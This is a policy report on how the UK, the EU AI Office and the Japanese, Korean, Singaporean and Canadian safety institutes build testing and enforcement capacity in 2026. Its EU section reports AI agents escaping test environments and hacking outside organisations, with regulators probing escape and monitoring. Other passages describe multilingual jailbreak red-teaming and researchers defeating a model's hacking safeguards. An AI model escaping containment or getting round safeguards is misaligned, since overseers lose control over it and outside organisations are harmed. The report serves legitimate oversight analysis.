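Britain's clearest gain in responsibility is in the International Network, which the United States was the first to chair. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, a role that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* describes as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI around the world. The American centre hosted the meeting where Britain took over, and stopped publishing only about six months later. The change therefore looks like an orderly handover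 between two working institutes, which is easier than taking over from one that has failed.

The Network continued after the American reports stopped. In July 2026, its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. The guidance builds most notably on a NIST document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). America's earlier public work thus remained useful to other countries. Britain also released an Engineering Playbook for evaluators in 2026 and has helped other governments directly. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the next year.

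It is less certain that Britain has made up for the loss of American public reports on frontier models. British reports can give outsiders some of the information that American ones used to provide, but Britain was already publishing them before June 2026. Neither the British institute's public work nor its budget shows that it tested additional models or subjects because the American centre had stopped. The institute's funding for the next four years was already in place, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

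Britain cannot take over some American functions. It can't run the NSA's classified tests, decide which models fall under an American order, or provide American agencies with a tester that answers to their own government. NIST's standards also have an authority with American companies and federal buyers that a British document would lack. When the White House asked companies to hold back their models in September, the British institute lost access for 17 days. Its larger budget and staff gave it no way to obtain the models without American consent.

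## What the European Union and its member states built

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission founded in 2024, can demand information and access from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union. Its authority comes from the EU's AI Act and covers American and Chinese developers because they sell to Europeans. A company that defies the office risks a fine and, in an extreme case, the loss of the EU market. The British institute, by contrast, can test a model only if its developer agrees, though refusing may damage the developer's reputation.

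### Duties on developers

Under the AI Act, anyone who provides a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks: models that help cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, escape human control, aid cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully or endanger fundamental rights.

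These duties are broad, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to deciding in advance how much risk they will accept, and to giving the AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of release. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must still show that they comply with the Act some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

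### The Commission's powers and their first use

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now use the following powers.

| Power | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes |
| Evaluate a model, directly or through outside experts | No |
| Require a developer to reduce a risk | No |
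| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
| Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent its first requests for information that week. The Commission asked AI developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, would not say which developers had received these questions. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can then be fined for not answering.

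The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests.

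On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. An institute without legal powers would have had to accept those documents or ask for more.

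Virkkunen confirmed the enforcement in a speech in Dublin the same day but did not name the companies. She had described the questions more fully on 9 October to the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. One topic was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

Some reports date the requests to August and others to October, probably because the Commission sent more than one round. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic additional questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

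Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, sent both companies its own demands for documents on 14 October.

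### Whether the Act covers models before release

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as having entered service because it escaped from a test, and said the law's drafters had not foreseen such escapes.

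A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The break-in affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

Bloomberg's sources described another argument, under which the incidents would count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would cover more cases than the first argument, because a company could break the law through poor precautions even if no European was harmed. It would also be easier to defend for a model already on sale, since a developer must keep assessing a model's risks after release. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* identifies one of the models in the Hugging Face attack as Sol, OpenAI's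 flagship, and reports that it appeared on a coding leaderboard that month. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the agents escaped, the exemption would be a weaker defence.

The outcome matters for the hedge because a safety institute can do the most good before a model is released. If Scannell is right, the AI Office can demand answers about a model only once its developer puts it on the EU market. The British institute can examine it earlier if the developer agrees. A model that a company used only internally might never come under the AI Office's supervision.

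The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although the British institute had tested it without any legal power to demand access. The AI Office could not enforce the Act until August, and even then a legal demand might have failed because Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale. The Commission has promised a plan for giving evaluators access to such models.

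### Staff and contractors

Soares reported on 30 July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Two days earlier, The Next Web had reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models, and in late September the New York Times reported about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The figures of 38, 36 and about 40 probably describe the same team. It appears to be much larger than the American centre, but its headcount is well under half the number of technical staff at the British institute. Some of its members may be lawyers or policy officials.

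According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed 38 posts for monitoring AI companies, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), however, wrote for the Associated Press in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the EU was adding these 38 people. Because the posts were still only proposed, the AI Office began enforcing the law without them. Five members of the European Parliament from different parties had warned in May that the office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

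More posts would not guarantee enough technical experts. The Commission normally hires only EU citizens and pays them on fixed scales, while the companies it supervises can recruit from anywhere and offer far higher pay. The citizenship rule particularly limits the EU's ability to compensate for political shocks elsewhere, because it would exclude many of the researchers whom a shock in Washington or London might displace. The AI Office recruited Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, but the Times found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

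The AI Office buys some of that knowledge from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for help assessing general-purpose models. Five of its six parts each cover one kind of danger, from chemical and biological weapons to "sociotechnical" risks, which are harms from how people and institutions use AI. The tender is worth about an eighth of what the British institute spends a year.

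Contractors can start work without waiting for new Commission posts, but the ones the EU has chosen make its capacity less independent than it looks. FAR.AI, a California non-profit, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will give the AI Office descriptions of possible threats, tests for them, and assessments of frontier models. The group also includes two research organisations, GovAI from Britain and SaferAI from France. The American non-profit SecureBio (2026), also a member, had already won a contract from the American centre for similar biological tests.

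SecureBio can use what it learns from one contract in the other, and European money might keep its team together if American funding stopped. But the shared contractor is also what reliability engineers call a coupling factor, because an American order that restricted its work with foreign governments would weaken European testing too.

### National institutes

France founded INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. It coordinates four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government data-science unit. These bodies already employed skilled engineers, so launching INESIA did not by itself add much capacity. But because they have separate budgets and other duties, much of their work should continue if a French government abolished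 INESIA.

France and the European Commission are both members of the International Network, but only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. France's institute, INESIA, can study a closed model if the developer cooperates, much as the British institute does, or it can work for the AI Office.

Germany has also set up an institute since the Network's launch, according to CEPA, and its Federal Office for Information Security has long experience finding weaknesses in computer systems. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, mainly regulates AI products and is less able to replace a laboratory that tests frontier models. National bodies could protect European expertise if the Commission lost interest, but they could not use the Commission's powers.

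### Which functions Europe took up

Europe has not replaced the public reports on leading models that the American centre stopped issuing in June 2026. The AI Office has paid for tests and may run them privately, but foreign institutes cannot check their own work against private results. The office can more easily test open-weight models, which it can download without permission. The Next Web reports that developers ranked one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3 from Moonshot, above leading American models on a coding leaderboard. Testing such a model could keep a European team in practice during a political shock in the United States. Enforcement would be harder, because nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

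EU research covers some subjects that Britain and the United States dropped. The British institute stopped studying bias in 2025, while the EU's contracts include sociotechnical risks. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* describes plans to build risk models and tests in that area. A researcher who could no longer study bias at the British institute might find related work in Europe. But the EU chose its subjects to enforce its own law, not to replace British work.

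Standards are a stronger case. The American institute once emphasised watermarks for AI-generated material, but its successor's announced priorities do not include them. Since 2 August, EU law has required new AI systems to mark such material so that software can detect it, and more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to do this. The safety Code of Practice gives American companies a common set of expectations that no longer depends on Washington's support. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, though, before the American change, so this hedge was not a response to it.

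Europe's enforcement powers added new capacity rather than replacing something lost elsewhere, because neither the American centre nor the British institute could fine a developer. The AI Office can press companies to fix problems that a tester relying on voluntary cooperation could only report, provided it knows enough to recognise them.

### Whether law is a sturdier hedge than goodwill

The AI Act would be hard to reverse. Amending it requires a Commission proposal and approval from the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments, so a new government in Paris or Berlin could not abolish the AI Office's powers by itself. A regulator can also publish unwelcome findings, because companies cannot withdraw its right to question them.

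But the EU can weaken a law without repealing it. Lawmakers agreed to delay most of the AI Act's high-risk rules within about eight months of the Digital Omnibus proposal, although they left the duties on general-purpose models in force. The Commission can also choose not to use its powers. American pressure does not always stop it from acting. It announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law despite the risk of an American reaction, and Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Still, the Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political group as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is too weak.

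Legal powers also achieve little without people who can judge the answers developers give. In an open letter to EU leaders, three advocacy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including test results and the amount of computing power used in training. The Scientific Panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argues that the AI Office should concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make better use of 38 people than inspecting the whole industry. SaferAI is one of the AI Office's contractors, so it knows some of the work involved.

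Even a well-staffed AI Office could not overrule the US government. As with a British testing law, a company facing conflicting orders might keep its model off the market. In Europe, that would also mean the Act no longer applied to the model. The Commission's powers are most useful when a company is reluctant to cooperate but free to do so.

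## What Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada built

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada each founded a safety institute in 2024, before the American and British institutes changed their names and priorities. None of the four institutes can fine a developer or order it to hand over a model. The figures for their funding and staff are incomplete, and some date from before 2026.

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | Canada |
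|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| Host | IPA, a government IT agency | ETRI, a state research institute | Nanyang Technological University | Federal innovation department |
| Budget before the 2025 changes | ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) in the 2024 supplementary budget | Unclear | Unclear | C$50 million (about $37 million) over five years |
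| Budget since | ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million) in the 2025 supplementary budget | Unclear | Unclear | C$50 million in the 2026 AI strategy |
| Staff | 31 in April 2026 | 8 at launch in 2024, with about 30 planned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Legal basis | No law of its own | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | No law of its own | No law of its own |
| Main public work | Guides for companies and a testing tool | Tests of AI agents with other institutes | Multilingual tests and research priorities | Research grants |

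### Japan's enlargement

Japan's institute mainly coordinates the work of other bodies. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and five related organisations that take part in its work. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance company Sompo. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. It adds that limits on civil servants' pay make recruitment harder.

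In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its draft plan for strengthening the country's AI safety institute, that the institute could not build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself. A national research institute had prepared data for testing Japanese-language models, and contractors such as NEC had built an automatic testing tool, which the safety institute then released under its own name. The safety institute did not look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to trigger or control a model's behaviour. Because it lacked staff and money, it had ended up producing only guides for companies.

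On 19 December 2025, Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, like Britain's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower, with 60 staff in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028. Britain was aiming for 300.

Japan's Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend the institute about 13 officials for a year or two each. Five would work on data quality, certification and guidelines for fields such as healthcare and robotics, and only three on security. These loans would spread knowledge of AI safety through the government, but the institute would keep losing people it had trained.

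The institute's new supplementary funding is about 23 times its earlier supplement, and roughly 70% of what the British institute spends in a year. But a supplementary budget doesn't guarantee the same amount next year, and some of the money will go to outside contractors. A policy group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had asked for steady annual funding and salaries above the civil-service scale. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office was still considering how to make the funding stable.

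In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic to share information on evaluation, develop tests and discuss the future of AI. The Cabinet Office's list of terms does not include testing models before release, although the governing party wants developers to commission such tests from the institute. The Cabinet Office plans to build a testing environment, then use it to check new models for dangers, including whether they could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Until then, Japan has the money and a mandate to replace some lost testing capacity, but few of the people it needs to do so.

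### South Korea's institute and its law

South Korea's institute opened in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, with eight people on loan from ETRI. The plan was to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* shows that the government had settled on about 30 by October 2024, after its officials had studied the British, American and Japanese institutes. Reaching 30 would therefore carry out a plan made before Trump returned to office.

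The AI Basic Act gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, which the other three institutes lack. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) devotes Article 12 to the institute. A government that wanted to end the institute's role would probably need the legislature to change the law.

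The law may protect the study of AI risks better than it protects the existing team. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the American think tank the Stimson Center, says the Act told the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" an institute to study those risks. A minister might be able to designate a different organisation, or leave the current one in place with less money. The Stimson Center also judged the government's 2025 preparations for the Act insufficient.

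### Canada's grants and the Montreal base

Canada put much of its early effort into research outside government. Its institute began with C$50 million over five years from the 2024 federal budget, according to Longterm Wiki's *Canadian AI Safety Institute*. According to Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025), CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's C$27 million research programme, which focuses on known and emerging risks rather than human extinction.

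The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, or about 9% of its total (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026). Its first ten projects received C$100,000 each (iNFOnews.ca, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). One team is building a tool to detect foreign interference, another is trying to stop models from memorising private information, and others work on misinformation. A grant of that size can support a student or two, but not a team that could test a frontier model at short notice.

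The government's June 2026 AI strategy committed another C$50 million. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) say the money is for expanding the institute so that it can track risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the strategy also promised about 70 more CIFAR research chairs at three national centres: Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. These chairs cover AI in general, so only some of the holders are likely to work on safety.

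Montreal has an unusual base for safety research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded Mila and led one of the first ten CIFAR projects, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. In 2025 he also founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI systems without goals of their own. This kind of research can continue without early access to an American company's models, though it still needs computing power. Researchers in Montreal could preserve and extend knowledge during a political shock, but they don't do a safety institute's routine testing. The city's prominence in the field also depends a good deal on Bengio.

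Canada has tied part of its programme to Britain's. In July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute and CIFAR would join the British institute's fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. CIFAR later contributed C$1 million, and four Canadian projects joined the scheme, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

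Canada and the United Kingdom went further on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) sets out plans to share information on frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Exchanges would be an inexpensive safeguard, because Canadians who had worked at the British institute in London could repeat its methods if it closed. But the two governments have only agreed to explore them. They also plan to share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, so a dispute with Washington could disrupt some of this cooperation.

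Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also talked to his G7 counterparts about a new international body for AI safety (CP24, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Signing the same declaration as a company doesn't by itself give an institute access to the company's models.

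### Singapore and the joint tests

Singapore has specialised in bringing other countries' testers together. The International Network has run three joint testing exercises, and Singapore helped lead all of them. American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first, a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, for the Network's launch in November 2024.

Singapore led the second exercise, with help from Japan, to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Testers used two models with public weights and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They tried to get harmful answers about violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and privacy, and tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards (GovInsider, *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*).

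In the third exercise, testers had models act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* lists the dangers as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cyberattacks.

The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the tests in English overall, according to the AI Security Institute. One model passed about 57% in its best language, and the other about 35%. In the earlier conversational exercise, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and subjects, and the data were limited, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much riskier agents are. English was slightly safer overall, but for some combinations of model and danger it was no safer than other languages, or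 less safe.

Nine of the Network's ten members took part in the third exercise. The exception was the United States, which had helped run the first. The others had enough skill and software to continue without it, which is some evidence that spreading safety institutions across countries protects them from political shocks. But the exercises used models that were already available, so they could not show whether the nine could replace American testing of unreleased models.

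These institutes add the most by testing AI models in different languages, which fills a gap that existed before 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Network members agreed in February 2026 that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures. An institute in London or Washington has less reason to look for weak safeguards in Telugu or Malay, and fewer staff who could judge the answers.

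The guidance members completed in Seoul in July 2026 gives more detailed advice on the evaluation practices they had already agreed on, such as how to record settings and scoring rules so that others can compare results. The AI Security Institute reports that members will next write guidance on other evaluation problems, especially those involving agents.

Singapore's institute published a paper on how to test a whole AI system. Canada's published one arguing that evaluators should share as much as possible except dangerous details, such as test questions about weapons. In a third paper, France's institute advised evaluators with little time or computing power to start with quick tests and continue only if they find signs of a problem. A small institute would need such advice if it were suddenly asked to do more.

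Some institutes have also begun to work in pairs. In January 2026, South Korea and Singapore completed a test of whether agents leak data during routine office tasks, and found leaks even when nobody was attacking the system (Werner, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, 2026). Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants (Akinai, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026). These links would still work if the British or American institute left the Network.

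Singapore's other main contribution is the Singapore Consensus, a list of the research problems that scientists from many countries consider most important for AI safety. The first edition, in 2025, divided these problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. In 2026, the Singapore institute published an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with a companion report on agents. The institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, published the same year, summarises tests in which participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks.

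Safeguards in those tests were weaker in regional languages than in English. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), by IMDA, the government agency that runs the challenge, lists Concordia AI from China and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras among the partners. Singapore can therefore work with both Chinese and Western groups, much as Swiss and Dutch scientists kept using research from both sides after 1914. That could preserve an exchange of ideas if relations between the United States and China worsened. But a shared list of priorities doesn't fund the research or provide models to study.

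### Newer institutes in Australia and India

Australia's institute began work in early 2026 with A$29.9 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*. It advises existing regulators and has research, engineering and policy teams. Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, called in May for spending up to A$100 million a year on it. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (QOSHE, 2026), she presented the institute as a way for Australia to lead a growing industry as well as manage risks.

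India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. It is not a member of the International Network, but Indian researchers take part in joint work such as Singapore's red-teaming challenge. Neither institute has existed long enough to show what it could do in place of another country's institute.

### Why the institutes grew

Japan's institute grew after the American and British changes, so its growth is the most likely of the four to be a response to them. But Japanese officials did not think they were replacing a retreating America. In January, Japan's industry ministry wrote in its plan for strengthening the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), that the United States was greatly increasing its ability to evaluate risky AI, and it wanted Japan to catch up. The plan's main purpose was to make companies confident enough to invest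 in AI, and its targets included one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of new AI systems and three data sets.

Japan has a reason to care about confidence in AI because relatively few people there use it. In 2024, only 27% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China, according to survey figures that Saito (2026), a Cabinet Office official, presented in *AISIへの期待*. The draft plan to double the institute's staff also urged ministry managers to use AI and offered small companies subsidies to adopt it (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*).

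The danger from AI became a larger motive in 2026. In June, Japan's government released a draft revision of the AI plan it had adopted only six months earlier. It had Claude Mythos and similar models in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, and wanted closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. The revision responds to more capable models, which would have worried Japan whatever happened to the American centre.

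National aims also shaped the other institutes. South Korea's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute would help domestic companies reduce risks that hold back their "global competitiveness" (Asia Business Daily, *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*). At the Canadian launch, Cam Linke, the head of Amii, said the research programme would make Canada the "top destination for secure AI adoption" (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Singapore plans to certify private companies that test AI, and its government pilot of such tests has covered 30 applications in 14 industries (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*).

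Canada's grants for misinformation research come closest to replacing lost American work, because the White House wanted to remove that subject from NIST's guidance. But Canada set up the grant programme in 2024, before the White House proposed the change.

An institute that helps companies adopt AI may be safer from budget cuts, because ministers who care little about extreme risks can still see its benefit. But its staff spend their time on problems other than those risks. A team that checks whether a hospital chatbot gives reliable advice in Japanese learns useful testing skills, but it would need different experts and secret information to test whether an AI system can help someone make biological weapons.

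### Elections and reliance on Washington

South Korea's institute has survived a severe political crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government opened it in November 2024, and Yoon declared martial law a week later. The National Assembly impeached him, and Lee Jae-myung, of the opposing party, won the election in June 2025. The institute continued its work, and Lee's government nearly tripled the national AI budget to 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). One change of government is limited evidence, and none of the other three institutes has faced a change of governing party.

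Japan has had three prime ministers since its institute opened, all from the Liberal Democratic Party. The plan to expand the institute survived the 2026 election, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. In Singapore, the People's Action Party has governed since 1959, so an election is unlikely to threaten the institute. The party itself could withdraw its support, and would meet little opposition if it did.

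Canada's institute survived the change of prime minister from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney, both Liberals, though DLA Piper notes that an online safety bill did not. The institute has no law of its own, so it could be more exposed if the Conservatives won. Carney won in 2025 partly because Canadians were angry at Trump's tariffs and talk of annexation. A shift in Washington can therefore push a neighbour's politics the other way, which would make the two countries' institutes less likely to fail at the same time.

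These domestic differences offer little protection where all four institutes depend on the United States. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release in June 2026 that was only for the United States, which excluded all four countries. The Cabinet Office describes only one agreement between Japan and a developer, and that developer is American. It also notes that the United States has signed agreements with Japan and South Korea that promote shared industry standards.

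The AI Basic Act, which provides for South Korea's institute, also places duties on American companies that sell AI there. If the US government pressed South Korea to weaken those duties, legislators might revise the act, and the institute could lose some of its legal protection.

Models developed at home could reduce this dependence. Japan's AI budget for the 2026 financial year is ¥502.7 billion, up from ¥196.9 billion the year before. More than three quarters of it is for a model that could control robots and other machines, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. South Korea is developing its own general-purpose model, and Canada's strategy calls for computing power, data and talent under Canadian control (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). National institutes could test such models whatever the US government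 decided, though they would learn less about the most dangerous abilities from weaker models. South Korea also plans to secure 260,000 advanced chips, and American companies design most such chips.

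## What the 2026 interruptions of access to American models show

Twice in 2026, decisions in the United States kept the newest American models from safety institutes abroad, while the institutes' staff, money and mandates stayed much the same. Economists call this kind of event a natural experiment, because it isolates one change that researchers didn't arrange. If spreading institutes across countries protected model access, at least one foreign institute should have kept its access when the others lost theirs.

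### Voluntary access before June

The American centre made its first agreements to test unreleased models in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 it announced similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated the older two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These were voluntary, like the British institute's agreements. The two institutes had also tested models together in late 2024, before the models were released.

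In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In April 2026, the British institute tested Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute's researchers considered it better at hacking than any other model they had evaluated (City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*).

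### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that the company's chief executive had refused.

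| Date | Event | Customers with access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of American organisations | Fable 5: none; Mythos 5: more than 100 organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No immediate change |
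| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: approved American organisations |

The order barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

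Export controls normally stop goods, software or technical knowledge from reaching particular countries. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds the department cited. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

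Such a letter can go out quickly. S&P Global quotes Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau issues the letters, as saying that they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

The legal basis was new and uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. To justify it, the department had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, however, that Fable 5 users receive answers to their requests without seeing the model's weights or code.

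The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of these answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code. Mayer Brown notes that the department's own bureau had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

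An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A ruling against the department could give foreign testers some protection under American law. But a ruling would probably take much longer than 18 days, so it would do little for an institute trying to test a model before release.

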